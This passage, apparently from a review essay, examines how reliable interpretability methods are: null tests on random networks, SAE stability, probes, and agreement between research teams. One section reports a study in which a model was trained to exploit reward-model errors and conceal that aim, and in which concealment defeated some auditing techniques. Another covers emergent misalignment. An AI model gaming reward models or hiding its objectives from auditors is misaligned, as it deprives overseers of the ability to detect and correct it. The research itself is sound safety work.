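| Chance | A result changes with the sample of sentences, or one test in a thousand passes by luck | Report the uncertainty and correct for the number of tests |
| Poor fit | Even the best single direction describes a circle of weekdays badly | Report how much the explanation gets wrong |
| Several explanations fit equally well | Two pathways can each produce the answer, and each of two teams finds a different one | Allow fewer kinds of explanation, or run more targeted interventions |
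| The measurement does not match the claim | A probe can read a feature, and a researcher concludes that the network computes it | Compare the result with random networks |

The paper treats having several equally good explanations as the deepest problem, because collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it. Comparing a trained network with random ones does not remove it either, so a finding can pass this null test and still be wrong.

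### Probes on random networks

To show how a null test works for probes, the paper compares a trained network with 100 copies that have random weights. It trains the same kind of probe on every copy and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

If no random copy matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 1%.

The first test used BERT and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At every layer, probes for whether a sentence was positive or negative did much better than guessing, which a researcher might normally report as a success. But they didn't do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer, so guessing was too weak a standard of comparison. A random network scrambles the numbers for each word consistently, so a probe can probably still learn to recognize words such as "awful". The result doesn't show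 that BERT fails to represent sentiment. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have made it significant.

Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did better. In BERT's middle layers they clearly beat the random copies, although by a smaller margin than they beat a simple baseline.

The third test searched a small language model from the Pythia family, a set of public research models, for the latitude and longitude of places. This time the random copies kept the trained word vectors, and only the layers that process them had random weights. The word vectors alone let a probe explain about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers improved it slightly. By the last layers, the difference between the trained model and the random copies was far too large to be due to chance.

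Much of the model's map of the world was therefore already in its word vectors, which is evidence against the claim that its later layers compute most of the map. The weaker claim that the model represents location linearly is unaffected, because training also produced the word vectors.

### SAEs on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a null test on SAEs by training them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. All the weights were random in one version, and all but the word vectors were random in another. As a control, they fed the trained models a new random vector each time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation.

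They then measured how easy the SAE directions were to interpret. One language model read the passages that most strongly activated a direction and wrote a description of it. A language model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a set of passages were the ones that activated the direction. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to guessing. The trained and random scores differed more in the smallest models. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also often similar for the two versions.

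A high score is thus weak evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. Suppose SAEs get high scores on 95% of trained networks and 90% of random ones. A high score has a likelihood ratio of 1.06 for the claim that training produced the features. Even five independent high scores would have a combined ratio of only 1.3. In the shared-flaw formula, a method that reports the same result for every network corresponds to an s close to 1.

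The features in the trained and random models still differed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activity spread across different tokens (words and word fragments). In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random models, most directions responded to one or a few tokens at every layer. The test therefore shows that an average score does not prove that features were learned, but it does not show that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

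Nor is a random network quite like a dead salmon, because text goes into it, and text has structure. Most words are rare, and only one token occupies each position. Suppose that a layer's input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of feature strengths, almost all zero, and the columns of D are the feature directions. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

This is the same short list of active features, expressed along new directions. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks with non-linear steps also seem to preserve this structure and may even strengthen it.

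An SAE that finds word-like features in a random transformer may therefore be detecting features that are really there, although training did not create them. This makes a random transformer a good null test for the claim that a network learned a feature, but a poor one for superposition, because even random word vectors can give tens of thousands of tokens their own directions in a few thousand dimensions. Heap's results are compatible with superposition in trained models, but some of it could come from the vocabulary, which would reveal little about whether a model also represents abstract concepts such as deception in superposition.

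How much trained and random networks differ also depends on the kind of data. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts are less directly visible in the input than words are, so a network would not represent them without training.

### SAEs with random parts

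Researchers can also randomize part of the SAE instead of the network. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which dictionary entries are active, and a decoder, which holds their directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with three restricted versions. One kept its random decoder directions fixed throughout training, another kept its random encoder fixed, and the third let the decoder directions move at most about 37 degrees from their random starting points.

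The handicapped SAEs scored close to the ordinary ones on standard tests. For interpretability they scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs, and for detecting a concept from a single dictionary entry they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. On a test of editing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

These figures overstate how random the SAEs were. The closest matches in editing came from the version whose directions could move. The editing score was 0.57 to 0.62 with fully random directions and about 0.63 with a random encoder. Reconstruction showed a similar pattern. One ordinary SAE accounted for 85% of the variation in the activations, the version with movable directions for 79%, and the fully random versions for about 60%.

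In a space with 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma 2 2B, a random direction typically has an overlap of only about 0.02 with any particular feature. Turning it 37 degrees toward the feature raises the overlap to about 0.6. An SAE can therefore learn a good deal even if all its directions stay within 37 degrees of their random starting points.

The result for detecting concepts is more damaging because even fully random directions could match the ordinary SAE. At one setting, both scored 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. This resembles the error in the salmon study, except that the researcher picks the best entry instead of the best spot in a brain.

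They also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and combined about 20 at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, each of the four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation. Three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

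That test shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the right features. It is less clear how often SAEs fail this badly on real models. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, interference from the other 19 typically changes the measured strength of any one feature by about √(19/100), or 44%. A layer with 2,304 dimensions would need more than 400 active features to produce the same interference. Real features may be harder to recover for other reasons, such as correlations between them. SAEs can still work in some conditions. When all the artificial features were equally common, TopK, the most successful design, recovered 99.9% of them.

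### Why right angles are weak evidence

Random directions also provide a null test for the right angles that Park and colleagues observed between directions for unrelated concepts. Such angles mean little in a large space, because two random directions there are usually almost perpendicular. Suppose one direction lies along the first axis of an n-dimensional space and another, of length one, is chosen at random. Their overlap is the first coordinate of the random direction. The squares of its n coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so the average square is 1/n and the overlap is typically about 1/√n. In three dimensions this is 0.58, or an angle of 55 degrees. In 4,096 dimensions it is 0.016, or 89 degrees, and an overlap above 0.1 would occur less than once in a billion pairs.

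In a high-dimensional space, directions are almost certain to be nearly at right angles whether or not they mean anything. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and finding such angles is very weak evidence that the directions are meaningful. Nearly parallel directions are stronger evidence because they rarely occur by chance. If the steps from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" had an overlap of 0.5 in 4,096 dimensions, that would be 32 times the typical overlap of random directions.

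Real activations do not spread evenly over all dimensions. If most of their variation lay in 20 dimensions, a typical random overlap would be 0.22, and an overlap of 0.5 would be much less surprising. A fairer comparison would pair the words at random, for example "man" with "queen" and "king" with "aunt", and check whether the steps from one word to the other are still parallel.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

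Interventions can fail a null test too, even though they are supposed to avoid the weaknesses of probes. Researchers often use them to check whether a network follows a particular algorithm. For example, a model should complete "Ana and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to" with "Ana". One possible algorithm tracks whether the giver is the first or second person named. If part of the activation stores this information, replacing that part with the one from a sentence where the giver is named first should change the answer to "Ben".

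The information may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first train a reversible map that gathers it in one place. They usually allow only linear maps, roughly equivalent to rotating the activation space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without a limit like this, researchers can perfectly match any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves it.

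The proof needs five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to lead to every output. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task. Each activation then identifies its input, so a sufficiently flexible map can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. It can work out the algorithm's variables from the activation and rearrange the activation to produce the required answer.

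Flexible maps can do this in practice, even where the last assumption fails. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Ana and Ben. With non-linear maps, 100% of the interventions on random networks had the predicted effect, although these networks could not do the task. Linear maps were nearly perfect only on the fully trained version of the largest model that the researchers followed through training.

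The proof therefore undermines a method rather than the linear representation hypothesis. The linear version of the method passed the null test for the variable in this task, which is some evidence that training made it linearly accessible. But a researcher whose linear map fails cannot simply try more flexible maps until one succeeds. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much.

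### Whether different models converge

Researchers can also compare models with one another to test whether a finding reflects something real. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. This is agreement between networks rather than between research programs, but it has often been cited as a sign that what researchers find inside networks is not arbitrary.

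Much of the evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures on Wikipedia. For each picture, one can list the ten others that an image model represents most similarly and the ten whose captions a language model represents most similarly, then count the pictures that appear on both lists. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an average overlap of 13.5% for one pair of models, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Huh and colleagues had found that the overlap was greater for more capable language models.

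In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić of EPFL shuffled which caption belonged to which picture as a null test, so any similarity that remained had to be an artifact. They found two artifacts that grow with the size of the models. First, measures that compare all the similarities between items at once give higher scores to wider models, even if their representations are unrelated. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives two 12-layer models 144 chances of a lucky match and two 48-layer models 2,304.

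Gröger and colleagues corrected each score by measuring how far it exceeded a threshold that shuffled data rarely reached. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction reduced the correlation between a common global measure and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For overlap between nearest neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to one another, but found little evidence of convergence on the overall arrangement.

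In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that the correction behind that conclusion can itself remove a trend. The correction's threshold depends on the score that shuffled data reach in the best-matching layers, which rises with the models' effective number of dimensions. In one family of language models, this changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its direction when they used a fixed middle or final layer instead of the best match. Global convergence is therefore neither proven nor ruled out.

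*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that models do converge globally if one considers only which items are connected and ignores the distances. The researchers linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible tree and found that more capable models shared more links. But such a tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbor. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the shared ones, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats the local one. The second finding by You, Jang and colleagues is more useful. Scores fell by about 94% when they required shared links to have closely matching lengths, so two models can agree on which items are close without agreeing on how close they are.

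Even the agreement about neighbors is fairly coarse. Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest are about the closest 1%, and may have little in common beyond showing a car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. The image model's nearest neighbors could now be cars in the same pose, while the language model's could be captions about the same make of car. Overlap stayed about the same as the collection grew when they counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. Agreement between two image models, or between two language models, also held up in the larger collection. Image and language models thus seem to agree on broad categories but much less on finer detail.

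These comparisons of nearest neighbors matter less for the claims about directions and superposition than they might seem to. Stretching or compressing distances without changing their order leaves every list of nearest neighbors the same. Two models could therefore have identical neighbors even if one stored a concept along a direction and the other along a curve.

### Numbers and the frequencies of text

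*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows more precisely how models can agree for a shallow reason. The researchers treated each model's vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 as a sequence and measured how strongly it repeated at different intervals. Repetition peaked clearly at intervals of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined, including transformers, networks of other designs and the GloVe word vectors.

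Fu and colleagues found the same peaks when they counted how often each number occurred in the training text, without training any model. The systems shared the peaks because of a common pattern in their data, so the peaks don't by themselves show that the systems had learned about even numbers and last digits.

A peak at 10 does not even guarantee that a linear probe can read the last digit. Suppose a model stores each number as its last digit plus b times the number formed by the remaining digits. The peak is the same size whether b is 0.001 or 1. If b is 0.001, the model stores 13 as 3.001 and 473 as 3.047, so numbers that end in 3 lie close together. If b is 1, it stores 4, 13 and 22 all as 4, so a probe cannot distinguish their last digits.

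Fu and colleagues found this difference in real networks trained on the same text. A linear probe identified the last digit about 87% of the time in a transformer but no more often than chance in an LSTM, an older kind of network, although the LSTM had a larger peak. The probe was right about 36% of the time on simple word vectors trained on the same text.

The researchers altered the transformer's training text to find out what it had learned from. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the numbers' overall frequencies, the peaks remained but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. When they kept the order of the numbers but moved them into unrelated passages, the probe was right about 36% of the time. Whether a linear probe can read the last digit therefore depends on how numbers are used in context, not only on how often they appear.

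Architecture also mattered, since the LSTM's digits became linearly readable after the researchers added residual connections, which let information bypass a layer and are also used in transformers. The models with linearly readable digits ranged from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. This supports a specific form of the weak linear representation hypothesis, namely that many language models represent a number's last digit in a way that a weighted sum can read. The result does not extend to every property of numbers, since probes for the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed close to chance in the models Fu and colleagues trained on ordinary text.

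## What happens when separate teams or methods study the same model

Researchers can also do the reverse of a null test by planting something in a model and checking whether separate teams find it. This is the most controlled way to study agreement, because the researchers who planted it know the right answer. Most comparisons between teams have no known answer, so they can show only where the teams agree and disagree.

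### A planted objective

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden aim and four other teams tried to discover it. The aim was to please *reward models*, programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The first group invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate. They taught Haiku about all 52 through artificial documents and trained it to exploit 47. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than 47 separate habits. Finally, the group trained it to conceal the aim.

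The four teams did not know any of this. After a period of open exploration, each received one example of odd behavior and had to explain its cause and list other behaviors with the same cause. The three teams that could search a sample of the model's training data gave the correct explanation and identified the 52 mistakes. The fourth team failed without being able to search that data.

Between them, the teams catalogued the model's odd answers and asked it to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also started its replies with a fake private note, after which it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. The best-performing team used an SAE, and one of its researchers found the crucial training documents in 90 minutes.

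The three teams that agreed were right, but they all made their breakthrough by finding the same small set of documents. Finding those documents in different ways protects against a mistake in any one search. All three teams might still have reported the same wrong answer if the first group had planted convincing but misleading documents in the training data.

The winning team had given the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors and looked through the SAE features that became active. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text with a similar meaning worked equally well, so the SAE's success also had a simpler explanation than it first seemed to. The SAE did better in another test, which used a chocolate omelette recipe the model had written. Searching the data for similar text returned only more recipes, but the SAE features active while the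 model wrote the recipe included some about reward models' mistakes. Switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, used the same documents to give Llama 3.3 70B the same hidden aim. Two techniques that had worked on the original model failed on the new one once it had learned to conceal its aim. In the original, making the model write the user's side of a conversation had revealed something about the mistakes in 1.2% of samples, and making it describe the assistant from outside had done so in 11.4%. In the new model, both rates fell to nearly zero. An SAE that had not been trained on the documents contained a feature that became active when the model exploited the mistakes, but the feature also responded to chemistry. Sheshadri and colleagues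 did not ask separate teams to audit the model, so they could not tell whether the feature would have revealed the aim.

In the original exercise, four teams studied the same model, which had one hidden aim, without an ordinary model for comparison. The exercise therefore could not measure how often teams agree on a hidden aim that does not exist. That rate matters most in deciding how much their agreement should raise confidence.

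### Three accounts of one small network

A dispute from 2023 and 2024 concerned a network that was small enough to examine completely, though nobody had planted an answer in it. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards. Given any two of these rearrangements, the network has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are only 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can test them all.

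Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Their four lines of evidence included a correlation between the network's outputs and those that matrix multiplication would produce, and a loss of performance when they removed the parts they had identified.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network on the same task and arrived at a different algorithm, in which neurons sort shuffles into classes. The simplest classes are even and odd shuffles, which amount to an even or odd number of swaps. Two shuffles of the same type combine into an even one, and two of different types into an odd one. A neuron can detect the difference by adding 1 for an even first shuffle and −1 for an odd one, and doing the opposite for the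 second shuffle. The total is 0 if the combined shuffle is even, and 2 or −2 if it is odd. The ReLU then turns −2 into 0, so the network needs another neuron with reversed signs to detect that case. Other neurons check in a similar way whether a given card has ended up in a given place. With five cards and five places, there are 25 such checks, enough to identify any shuffle.

Stander and colleagues tested an unusual prediction of this account, that replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help because the ReLU loses information by discarding negative totals, whereas the absolute value turns −2 into 2. They made the replacement in 128 trained networks, and the average loss fell. They also found that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted their own account just as well, and they could not reproduce the rest. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the first account, had encouraged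 them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but neither had explained how the neurons work together. They found that the matrices from the first account rearrange a small set of vectors much as the shuffles rearrange cards. A neuron built from such a set automatically has the properties both earlier teams had noticed.

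Wu and colleagues also held the explanations to a stricter standard. Someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying every input. They turned their explanation into a program that does this about three times as fast as trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and guaranteed nothing for about half, many of which turned out to depart from the explanation. A similar program based on sorting into classes guaranteed nothing for any network. That is only weak evidence against sorting, because Wu's team may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they turned an informal account into a program.

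They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the sorting account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction. When interventions give similar results whether an account is true or false, those results have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so they provide little evidence for the account even if they match its predictions.

The three teams all see the same patterns in the weights, and this agreement deserves considerable trust. The algorithm, however, is an inference from those patterns. Chughtai's four lines of evidence did not amount to four separate pieces of support for it, because a rival algorithm could explain most of them at once.

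### Two descriptions of addition

Researchers have given seemingly conflicting accounts of how language models add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that models place numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. A number's position around the coil records its place in a repeating cycle, such as the cycle of last digits, and its position along the spring's length records its size.

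The researchers tested whether the helix was more than a flexible curve by fitting it to 80% of the numbers and using it to replace activations for the other 20%. It still worked better than a standard statistical summary of the activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. Removing the helix's dimensions harmed addition about as much as removing the whole layer. But on other tasks with numbers, the helix did not capture everything the model needed.

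*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) examines individual neurons and describes a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favor certain answers. One neuron promotes "5", "005" and "05", and the researchers classed it under two rules, one for results from 4 to 6 and one for results that match the pattern 005. Anthropic's researchers, using circuit tracing, similarly describe part of addition as a lookup table, with features for particular combinations of last digits.

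If a model represents numbers on a helix that places their last digits around a circle, a neuron with a suitable threshold can respond only to 5, 15, 25 and so on. The neuron can then look exactly like a rule for numbers ending in 5, but the rule and the helix would describe the same representation. Similarly, a probe can pick out Monday even though the weekdays form a circle.

This removes the contradiction about how models represent numbers, but not the disagreement about how they get from two numbers to a sum. A useful test would move an activation along the helix from 13 to 14 and see whether the digit-specific neurons that normally respond to 14 become active in place of those for 13. If they did, the rules would depend on the helix, whereas if the neurons for 13 stayed active, the rules would have to depend on information stored elsewhere. Until someone runs such a test on a single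 model, the two descriptions neither confirm nor refute each other.

### The same method from different starting points

Results can differ even when the team, method, model and data are the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much an SAE's features depend on the random numbers it starts training from. They trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in those numbers and matched each feature in one with a partner in the other. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

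SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, while smaller SAEs on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in another SAE responded to fragments of foreign words.

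Failing to find a feature in a second SAE is therefore weak evidence against it, since most features would be missing anyway. Finding it again is much stronger evidence that it did not arise by chance, because two random directions in a large space almost never have a cosine similarity as high as 0.7. This holds only if the two SAEs started from different random seeds. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed, so similarities between those SAEs may partly reflect that shared seed.

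Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures look better than those for Llama, but the model was smaller and the matching rule was looser because it compared only decoder directions.

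The unstable features mattered less. Removing them barely affected how well the SAE reconstructed the activations, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

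The unstable directions from one run still lay in much the same subspace as those from another, so they were not just noise. Two SAEs can cover the same plane with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data containing 80 ordinary features and 20 that shared a plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features in almost every run, but recovered each of the other 20 in only about a quarter of runs.

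In GPT-2, this subspace is large. By one measure, the unstable directions spread over about 60% of the available dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of any direction, so only overlap above that level is informative. The finding supports the claim that separate runs find some of the same structure more than it supports any particular list of features.

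The stable features also passed a null test that feature descriptions had failed. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred across runs, although many still received high interpretability scores. Stability can therefore help distinguish what a network has learned from what an SAE will find in any network. But stability alone is not sufficient evidence, because a method can give consistent results by missing the same things every time. SAEs with the standard ReLU design were far more stable (only 0.3% of their features were unstable) but reconstructed the activations less well.

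### One direction for bad behavior

In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained further on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, begins to behave badly on unrelated topics. Several groups traced this to something like a single direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that one group found SAE features for a "misaligned persona", another compared activations under instructions to be evil with those under instructions to be kind, and a third compared activations for misaligned answers with those for aligned ones.

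The third group, Anna Soligo and colleagues, obtained the best-known result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that they trained models on different harmful datasets and found misalignment directions whose cosine similarity to each other was above 0.8 in nearly all layers. Removing one model's direction from every layer reduced its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

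But the group found a very different direction when it trained a model through an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, that could add only one fixed direction to the activations. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the average difference between misaligned and aligned activations. Random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.014 in magnitude, so the two directions were slightly more alike than chance but nearly at right angles.

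Both measurements can be correct. Suppose the adapter adds (1, 0), which causes later layers to add (0, 10). The total change is (1, 10), which has a cosine of only 0.10 with the adapter's direction even though the adapter caused all of it. Something similar may have happened here, since the adapter's effects grew more like the average difference in later layers, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. But groups that agree that "a single direction controls the behavior" may mean either the direction that starts the process or the one that carries it later on.

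The models also had much in common. Nadaf points out that all of Soligo's models started from one released model, so their agreement shows that different training data push that model the same way. The medical, financial and sports datasets were also similar, since they all consisted of people asking for advice and getting harmful answers. Li and colleagues varied the data more by including insecure code and rewriting some datasets as programs with the same content. The agreement held between datasets of advice or general conversation but mostly disappeared between those datasets and code.

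| Model | Datasets whose directions Li and colleagues compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---:|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes rewritten as code | −0.12 |

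In the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) likewise found that directions from different datasets were nearly perpendicular in a related setting.

Schupbach recommends this kind of comparison. The dataset in a different format showed that format mattered, while three more advice datasets would have produced more agreement without testing this.

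Some of the agreement holds in a narrower form. Before any harmful training, Nadaf extracted a small subspace from a model by running it on identical text with instructions to be either reckless or careful. Removing this subspace throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left them at 27.5%. Removing Nadaf's subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have removed the model's ability to take on a bad character at all. Removing the subspace only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment.

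In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied *attention heads*, components that move information between words, instead of directions. They ranked 368 heads in each of three misaligned versions of one Qwen model, and three heads appeared in every top five. Random rankings would produce about 0.001 such heads on average. Restoring each model's top five heads to their original behavior reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9%, from 50.7% to 12.5% and from 41.7% to 11.1%, much more than restoring random heads did. Chance cannot explain the overlap, but the shared starting model and the use of advice datasets for all three versions might. The study did not include a model trained on insecure code, the case in which the agreement on directions had failed.

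### Seventy teams and one dataset

All these comparisons involve a handful of teams. Neuroscientists have run a much larger one, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites as part of neuroscience's reckoning with unreliable methods. *fMRI data of mixed gambles* describes the brain scans it used, from 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Seventy teams received the same scans and answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a certain brain region was related to a certain feature of the task, as *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* explains.

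According to *The Failure of Blobology*, a critical commentary on the study, 84% of the teams answered yes to one question, about 6% to each of three others, and between roughly a fifth and 37% to each of the remaining five. If 37% of teams say yes, two teams picked at random give the same answer 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. All the teams had the same data, so the differences came from the analysis.

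Agreement was higher in *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, where 38 groups or individuals analyzed recordings of brain activity measured with light. At least 80% agreed on five of seven hypotheses about groups of people. Agreement was lower on hypotheses with weak or inconsistent support in earlier research. Well-studied effects may be easier to detect, but the analysts could also have known which answers to expect. Interpretability researchers could too when they test a famous claim, such as the claim that models represent concepts as linear directions.

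A similar study of interpretability would give many teams the same model and ask them about specific claims, each naming a layer, a feature and a set of inputs. The teams would work without contacting each other and submit every answer, including failures. They would also record their tools so the organizers could check whether teams that used the same SAE made the same errors. Each team would state in advance which questions its explanation should answer, what form the explanation may take and how to measure its errors, following the proposals in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

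Interpretability has an advantage over brain imaging because researchers can build the right answers into a model, as Anthropic did. They could train some models to have a property and others to lack it, and include some partly randomized models. They could then measure how often teams agree on true claims and on false ones. These two rates determine the likelihood ratio.

In such a study, the number of claims would matter more than the number of teams. Agreement can raise confidence from 20% to 95% only if the chance of a shared flaw is below about 1.3%. Even if the teams never agreed on a false claim, they would have to test about 230 false claims to show with 95% confidence that the chance is that low, because 0.987²³⁰ is about 0.05. Ten teams testing 230 false claims would therefore reveal more about shared errors than seventy teams testing nine. The claims would also have to vary in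 kind, since 230 versions of one claim might all trigger the same flaw or all avoid it.
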